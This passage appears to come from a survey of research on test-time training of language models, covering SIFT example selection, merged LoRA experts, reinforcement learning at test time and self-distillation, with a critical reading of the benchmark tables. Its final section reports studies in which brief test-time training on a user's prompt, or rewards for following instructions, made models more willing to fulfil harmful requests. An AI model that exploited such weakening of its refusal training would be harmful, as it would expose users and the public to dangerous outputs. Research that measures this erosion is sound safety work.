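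SIFT did best when each method used the same number of examples. On six of the datasets, it scored 69.8 after 20 examples, compared with 72.8 for retrieval and 72.1 for HullFT (lower is better). On all 12 datasets, it scored 65.9 after 50 examples, compared with 67.7 for HullFT. These results are good evidence that SIFT's advantage is real, because Khamis and Maalouf were promoting a rival method.

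SIFT's advantage mostly disappeared when the methods were given equal time. In 1.75 seconds of selection and training, SIFT reached 78.3, retrieval 78.4 and HullFT 74.5. SIFT had time for only 11 examples, while retrieval had time for 15. SIFT did slightly worse than retrieval on ten of the 12 datasets and matched it on average because of its results on NIH Grants and patents, the two datasets where the original study found its largest gains.

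In a later study, selecting 50 examples with SIFT took about half a second, roughly as long as five gradient steps. This was much slower than in the original study, where SIFT added less than 5% to retrieval time. Retrieval took Hardt and Sun 1.35 seconds on average, so that would be less than about 0.07 seconds. Differences in hardware or software might explain the gap. The extra half a second hardly matters in a full run of 50 steps, which took over six seconds.

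HullFT's results also suggest that repetition is important. Khamis and Maalouf's method scored 81.4 when it had to choose 20 different texts, and improved to 74.0 when it kept the most useful of these and repeated them.

*Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) includes "SIFT-based selection" as a baseline in a comparison of ways to choose examples for a prompt. But the score it describes is based on shared templates and key phrases, which is not SIFT's rule, so the comparison does not test SIFT.

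### Predicting the error and stopping early

A system could use σₙ, SIFT's uncertainty about a prompt after n picks, to decide how long to train if σₙ predicted the model's error. After 50 steps, the linear correlation between σₙ and bits per byte was 0.44, and the rank correlation was 0.50. This is a useful signal given that σₙ is computed only from the embeddings, without the language model. But a linear correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in error.

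Multiplying σₙ by the untuned model's bits per byte raised the rank correlation to 0.68. A system can't do this in practice, because computing bits per byte requires the text it is trying to predict. Part of the improvement is also expected, since texts that are hard to predict before tuning tend to stay hard afterwards.

Hübotter and colleagues used σₙ to build an adaptive version of SIFT. They assume that tuning divides bits per byte by about 1/σₙ, and stop before step n if this predicted gain is less than αn, where α sets how much gain each step must bring. With α = 0.1, training reaches step 20 only if σₙ has fallen to 0.5 or less. Because σₙ depends only on which examples SIFT picks, a system can compute the stopping point before training.

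Adaptive stopping did slightly better than giving every prompt the same number of steps, for the same average compute. The experiment capped training at 50 steps, so the two methods converge as the average approaches 50. The group expects a larger benefit without the cap, but did not test this.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

A simpler way to use the selected examples is in-context learning, which places them in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hübotter and colleagues put as many of SIFT's picks as would fit before each test text, and compared the result with fine-tuning:

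| Model | In-context learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2-large | 89.4 | 74.9 |
| Phi-3 | 87.1 | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat in-context learning on the GPT-2 models. But GPT-2's context window holds only 1,024 tokens, so probably just a few of the 50 examples fit in its prompt, while fine-tuning used them all. Phi-3 had room for 4,096 tokens, and its difference of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either score. In-context learning was better on five of the 13 datasets. The result is weak evidence about current models, which accept far longer prompts. Fine-tuning may still need less compute when there are many examples, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

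Even with Phi-3, fine-tuning did far better than putting examples in the prompt, both on GitHub (46.5 against 71.3) and on DeepMind Math (75.3 against 100.8, where the examples did not help at all). The group describes these as tasks that require more complex reasoning, but bits per byte doesn't show whether a model reasons better. DeepMind Math consists of problems and answers in a few fixed formats, and a model can predict such text better just by learning the formats.

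### The Pile record

Test-time fine-tuning with SIFT lowered Phi-3's score on the Pile from 0.679 to 0.595 bits per byte. The score of Llama-3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 0.640 to 0.557. The best untuned model in the comparison, Google's Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.629. Hübotter and colleagues call their results a new state of the art and conclude that scaling up pre-training is not the only way to reach it.

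The comparison favours the tuned models, because they could search the Pile's training set for every test text and the others could not. Some of the gain may just come from familiarity with the Pile. The *Reproducibility Report*, which tested retrieval but not SIFT, found that test-time training helped models that had not trained on the Pile more than it helped one that had.

Published scores for some of the largest older models exclude Wikipedia. Without Wikipedia, Phi-3 with SIFT scored 0.599 and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, scored 0.601, which is a tie given that Phi-3 was tested on only about 180 texts. Llama-3.2 scored 0.559, a clear lead, though it has the same advantage of searching the Pile.

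All of these experiments measured text prediction rather than success at a task. A model can lower its bits per byte on GitHub by memorising a project's licence notice and still write no better code. Hübotter and colleagues suggested code generation as one of the next tests, and the group later found that supervised fine-tuning at test time can make a model worse at solving problems.

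## The group's later work on training language models at test time

In 2025, Krause's group worked on three issues that SIFT had left open. Every prompt needs its own round of training, which is slow. It was unclear why a little extra training on related text should help a model that may have seen that text before. It was also unknown whether the method helps a model solve problems. Work on this last issue led the group away from supervised fine-tuning.

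### Doing the training in advance

Test-Time Model Merging does nearly all of the training before the prompt arrives. In *Local Mixtures of Experts*, Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) split a text collection into clusters of similar embeddings and train a separate LoRA adapter, called an expert, on each cluster. They also store each cluster's average embedding, scaled to length 1. Since every text belongs to one cluster, training 100 experts takes no more compute than fine-tuning one model on the whole collection.

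When a prompt arrives, the system takes three steps:

1. It compares the prompt's embedding with each cluster's average and converts the similarities into weights with a softmax.
2. It drops the experts whose weights fall below a small threshold and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
3. It adds up the remaining experts' changes to the model in those proportions, and answers with the single merged model.

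For a model with 1 billion parameters and ten active experts, selecting the experts takes about 5 milliseconds, loading them 30 and merging them 80. The total, 115 milliseconds, is about the time the model needs to generate 20 tokens. A gradient step on the same model takes about 150 milliseconds, so 100 steps take 15 seconds. The drawback is memory use, since each expert occupies 172 megabytes and 100 of them need about 17 gigabytes. They can be stored in ordinary memory rather than the scarcer memory of a graphics card.

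The group measured accuracy by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always hesitated evenly between eight tokens would score 8, and lower is better. These are the results with 100 experts, for Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion):

| Method | Wikipedia, Llama | Wikipedia, Qwen | Python code, Llama | Python code, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
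| Untuned model | 8.674 | 8.570 | 2.611 | 2.335 |
| One model fine-tuned on everything | 7.849 | 7.702 | 2.581 | 2.317 |
| Ten merged experts | 7.510 | 7.080 | 2.492 | 2.287 |
| Test-time training | 7.559 | 7.231 | 2.441 | 2.177 |

Merging beat test-time training on Wikipedia. But ordinary fine-tuning, which ignores the prompt, already gave 65% to 74% of test-time training's improvement on Wikipedia, so it is a weak test of tailoring a model to a prompt. Python code is a better test because ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped. On code, merging achieved 70% of test-time training's improvement with Llama but only 30% with Qwen. The comparison also used the 100 nearest neighbours for test-time training rather than examples selected by SIFT, although code was one of the areas where SIFT had gained most over retrieval.

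Bertolissi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a single expert's output can differ from the output of a model trained on the prompt's neighbours. The bound shrinks as clusters get smaller, which suggests using as many experts as possible. In practice, 100 experts did better than 10, but 1,000 did no better than 100. The group suggests that very small clusters fragment knowledge, so the system has to merge more experts, which may interfere with one another.

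The only task tested was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy rose from 48.1% for a fine-tuned model to 48.7% with ten experts.

### Why training on familiar data helps

Test-time training can help when the prompt is unusual or the data store contains new information. In *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues ask why it also helps on familiar data. They argue that even large models are too small to represent everything accurately at once, and that local training lets a model use its capacity for what matters to the current prompt.

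Their argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents each concept as a direction in its embedding space. Because there are many more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and activating one concept partly activates others. A single output layer must work despite this interference for every possible input. But only a few concepts are relevant near any one input, so an output layer trained on similar examples can avoid most of the interference.

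The group tested this on ImageNet with 512-dimensional embeddings from CLIP, an image model. The group then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with a few concepts from a large dictionary, in this case 16 of 4,096. A linear classifier trained on the whole dataset, using embeddings rebuilt from these concepts, was 71.26% accurate. Training a separate classifier for each test image on its 50 nearest neighbours raised accuracy to 72.56%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The experiment chose the neighbours by plain retrieval, so the result is not evidence about SIFT.

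The 50 neighbours together activated about 180 concepts, yet a local classifier restricted to about 40 did just as well. This fits the claim that only a few concepts matter locally. The idea that the model has to forget other things to free up capacity has less support. On MNIST, output layers trained for individual images had 36% accuracy on the full test set, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. But on ImageNet with the original CLIP embeddings, they lost only 1.3 points on the full test set, so the local gain there did not require much forgetting.

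The paper's theory also covers an idealised case in which a neighbourhood of k examples depends on about s of d₁ concepts. The squared error of local training is then at most proportional to s·log(d₁/s)/k. This is a good rate, but it assumes that local training finds a solution that uses few concepts, which the group observed on ImageNet but did not prove. To show that global training can fail, the group constructs an example in which global training has an error of 1 − d₂/d₁, where d₂ is the number of embedding dimensions. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The example is very artificial because its true function is f(x) = 1, which a linear model with an intercept would fit exactly.

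If test-time training works because models have limited capacity, larger models should benefit less from it. Hübotter and colleagues found that they did on MNIST, ImageNet and the Pile. For the Pile, they tuned Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on 50 nearest neighbours.

This finding is compatible with the group's earlier suggestion that SIFT's advantage grows with the strength of the model, because that suggestion was about SIFT's lead over retrieval, not the gain over no tuning at all. In the SIFT experiments, retrieval helped Phi-3 much less than GPT-2, while SIFT's lead over retrieval was slightly larger. The choice of examples therefore seems to have accounted for a larger share of a smaller total benefit, though the Phi-3 figures are rough. SIFT's lead can't grow indefinitely if the total benefit keeps falling.

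### From imitation to reinforcement learning

In a November 2025 talk, *Test-Time Training Agents to Solve Challenging Problems*, Hübotter gave a second reason for test-time training: it lets a model keep learning after it receives a task. The group found that supervised fine-tuning was surprisingly bad for this purpose.

An appendix to *Learning on the Job* describes an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same competition problems they then tested it on, using solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Accuracy still dropped to nearly zero at first and took hundreds of gradient steps to start rising, although the model's prediction error on the solutions fell smoothly throughout. The model copied superficial habits, such as writing "Wait" over and over, before it learned any of the reasoning. A smaller Llama model also got worse after one pass through human-written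 solutions to school maths problems.

This is a serious problem for test-time fine-tuning, which usually stops after 50 or 100 steps. But the experiment used long solutions in another model's style, selected without SIFT or retrieval. It therefore does not show that all supervised test-time training harms reasoning.

The group therefore switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. The group's method, TTC-RL, needs a way to check answers but doesn't need worked solutions. SIFT first selects 1,000 problems from a collection of about 265,000 in maths, coding and general reasoning. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program or a small verifier model marks each attempt. GRPO, a standard algorithm, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Two passes over the problems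 take 250 training steps and 32,000 attempts. That is far too much to do for every prompt, so in most experiments the group trained once for a whole benchmark. When it trained separately for each of the 30 questions in AIME25, a maths competition, the results were even better.

SIFT's rule doesn't consider a problem's difficulty, which affects how much a model learns from it in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the average strength of the training signal is 2√(p(1−p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.44 at p = 0.05. In one extension, the group restricted SIFT to problems with an estimated success rate between 20% and 60%, which improved the results of a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters.

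These are the main results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | Random problems | SIFT's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (maths) | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME25 (maths) | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Codeforces (coding) | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeElo (coding) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

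Training on random problems accounts for about 70% of the average gain. SIFT's selection adds the most on AIME24, CodeElo and Codeforces. On AIME25, its lead is one question out of 30. Its lead is smallest on LiveCodeBench v6, which the group included because its problems are recent and therefore less likely to have been in the model's original training data.

Random selection did better than SIFT in 7 of 31 comparisons across three models and 12 benchmarks. These seven included AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3-4B, and three of the five easier benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

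The scores are also somewhat inflated. The researchers tested each model every ten steps, smoothed the results over three tests, and reported the highest value. Choosing the highest value on the test set favours both kinds of training over the untrained model, though it should have less effect on the comparison between the two kinds of training.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the right format or within the length limit. The group estimates a lower bound on the gain from better reasoning by assuming that badly formed answers are no more likely to contain correct reasoning than well-formed ones. Under this assumption, better reasoning accounts for at least 15 of the 18 points Qwen3-8B gained on AIME25 and at least 6 of the 16 it gained on MATH500. For Qwen3-4B on AIME25, the bound is −19 points, so format and length could explain the entire gain, but this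 doesn't mean that the model's reasoning got worse.

*Learning on the Job* does not compare SIFT with nearest-neighbour retrieval. The experiments therefore support choosing relevant problems, but they don't show that SIFT's way of avoiding redundancy helps. The group also reports that the results hardly depend on SIFT's parameter λ′.

### Learning from the question itself

Qwen3-4B did better on AIME with a rival method than with TTC-RL. The rival method trained the model on the test questions themselves instead of practice problems, and rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The group concluded that its fixed collection of problems limited TTC-RL for stronger models.

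Its next method also learns directly from the question. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, start from the observation that a pass or fail mark wastes information. When a program crashes, the error message often shows what went wrong. Their method, SDPO, uses the same model in two roles. The student answers question x. The teacher is the same model with the feedback f added to its prompt, and it assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the student's answer y without writing an answer of its own. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

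L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎))

Here π gives the model's next-token probabilities, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and KL measures the difference between two distributions. The teacher's predictions are held fixed when the gradient is computed.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the "+ 1" looks like a mistake. If its probability fell from 0.8 to 0.1, its training signal would be log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, while tokens that the feedback didn't affect would get a signal near zero. GRPO would instead penalise every token of the failed answer equally.

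This matters most for problems that the model has never solved. GRPO can't learn from pass or fail marks until the first success, but SDPO can learn from every failure. The group tested this on nine very hard LiveCodeBench questions, each of which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model. Keeping earlier feedback in the prompt succeeded in only 35.6%, perhaps because the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts.

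Each of the nine questions is worth 11 percentage points, so SDPO's lead over repeated sampling amounts to about one question. On 19 somewhat easier questions it led by 78% to 72%, again about one question. SDPO's speed is the stronger result, as it needed roughly a third as many attempts to reach a 22% success rate on the very hard questions. The initial teacher could not solve most of these questions even with feedback, so the model did not simply copy solutions it could already produce.

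SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. In ordinary training on LiveCodeBench, it brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, but it did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also needs informative feedback, which many tasks other than coding don't provide. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026), the group turned to conversations with users as a source of feedback.

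Other researchers are trying to remove the need for an outside check. *Test-Time Self-Play* (November 2026) is an attempt to scale test-time training without a verifier, and *Beyond Self-Consistency* (November 2026) combines self-distillation with training on unlabelled test questions. However, a model that generates its own training signal may reinforce its mistakes.

### Effects on other abilities and on safety training

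A model specialised for one task may get worse at others. After TTC-RL, models did best on their target benchmarks and much worse on unrelated ones. The group reports these scores relative to models trained for other targets, so it is unclear how far they fell below the original model's. TTC-RL also omits the usual GRPO penalty for moving away from the original model, because the model only needs to do well on the target tasks. Restoring the original weights afterwards undoes any damage, but the model still answers the current prompt with the altered weights.

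SDPO seems to harm a model's other abilities less than GRPO or supervised fine-tuning does. After training with SDPO on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's average score on four other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 for GRPO and 41.4 for supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The largest drop was in creative writing, from 13.7 to 11.1. These figures come from one long training run on many questions, not from test-time training on a single hard question.

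The group's experiments did not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after such updates. Two outside studies from 2026 tested this for related methods. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) gave models ten tries at each harmful request. They found that training briefly on the user's prompt alone raised the average share of requests that models fulfilled at least once from 4% to 17%. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were almost unaffected.

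Reinforcement learning on maths looks safer. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths questions, rewarding the most common answer. The models' willingness to fulfil harmful requests stayed about the same, apart from one large decrease. But when the researchers added harmless instructions to the training questions, this willingness rose in all three models tested. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. Neither study tested SIFT, TTC-RL or SDPO.
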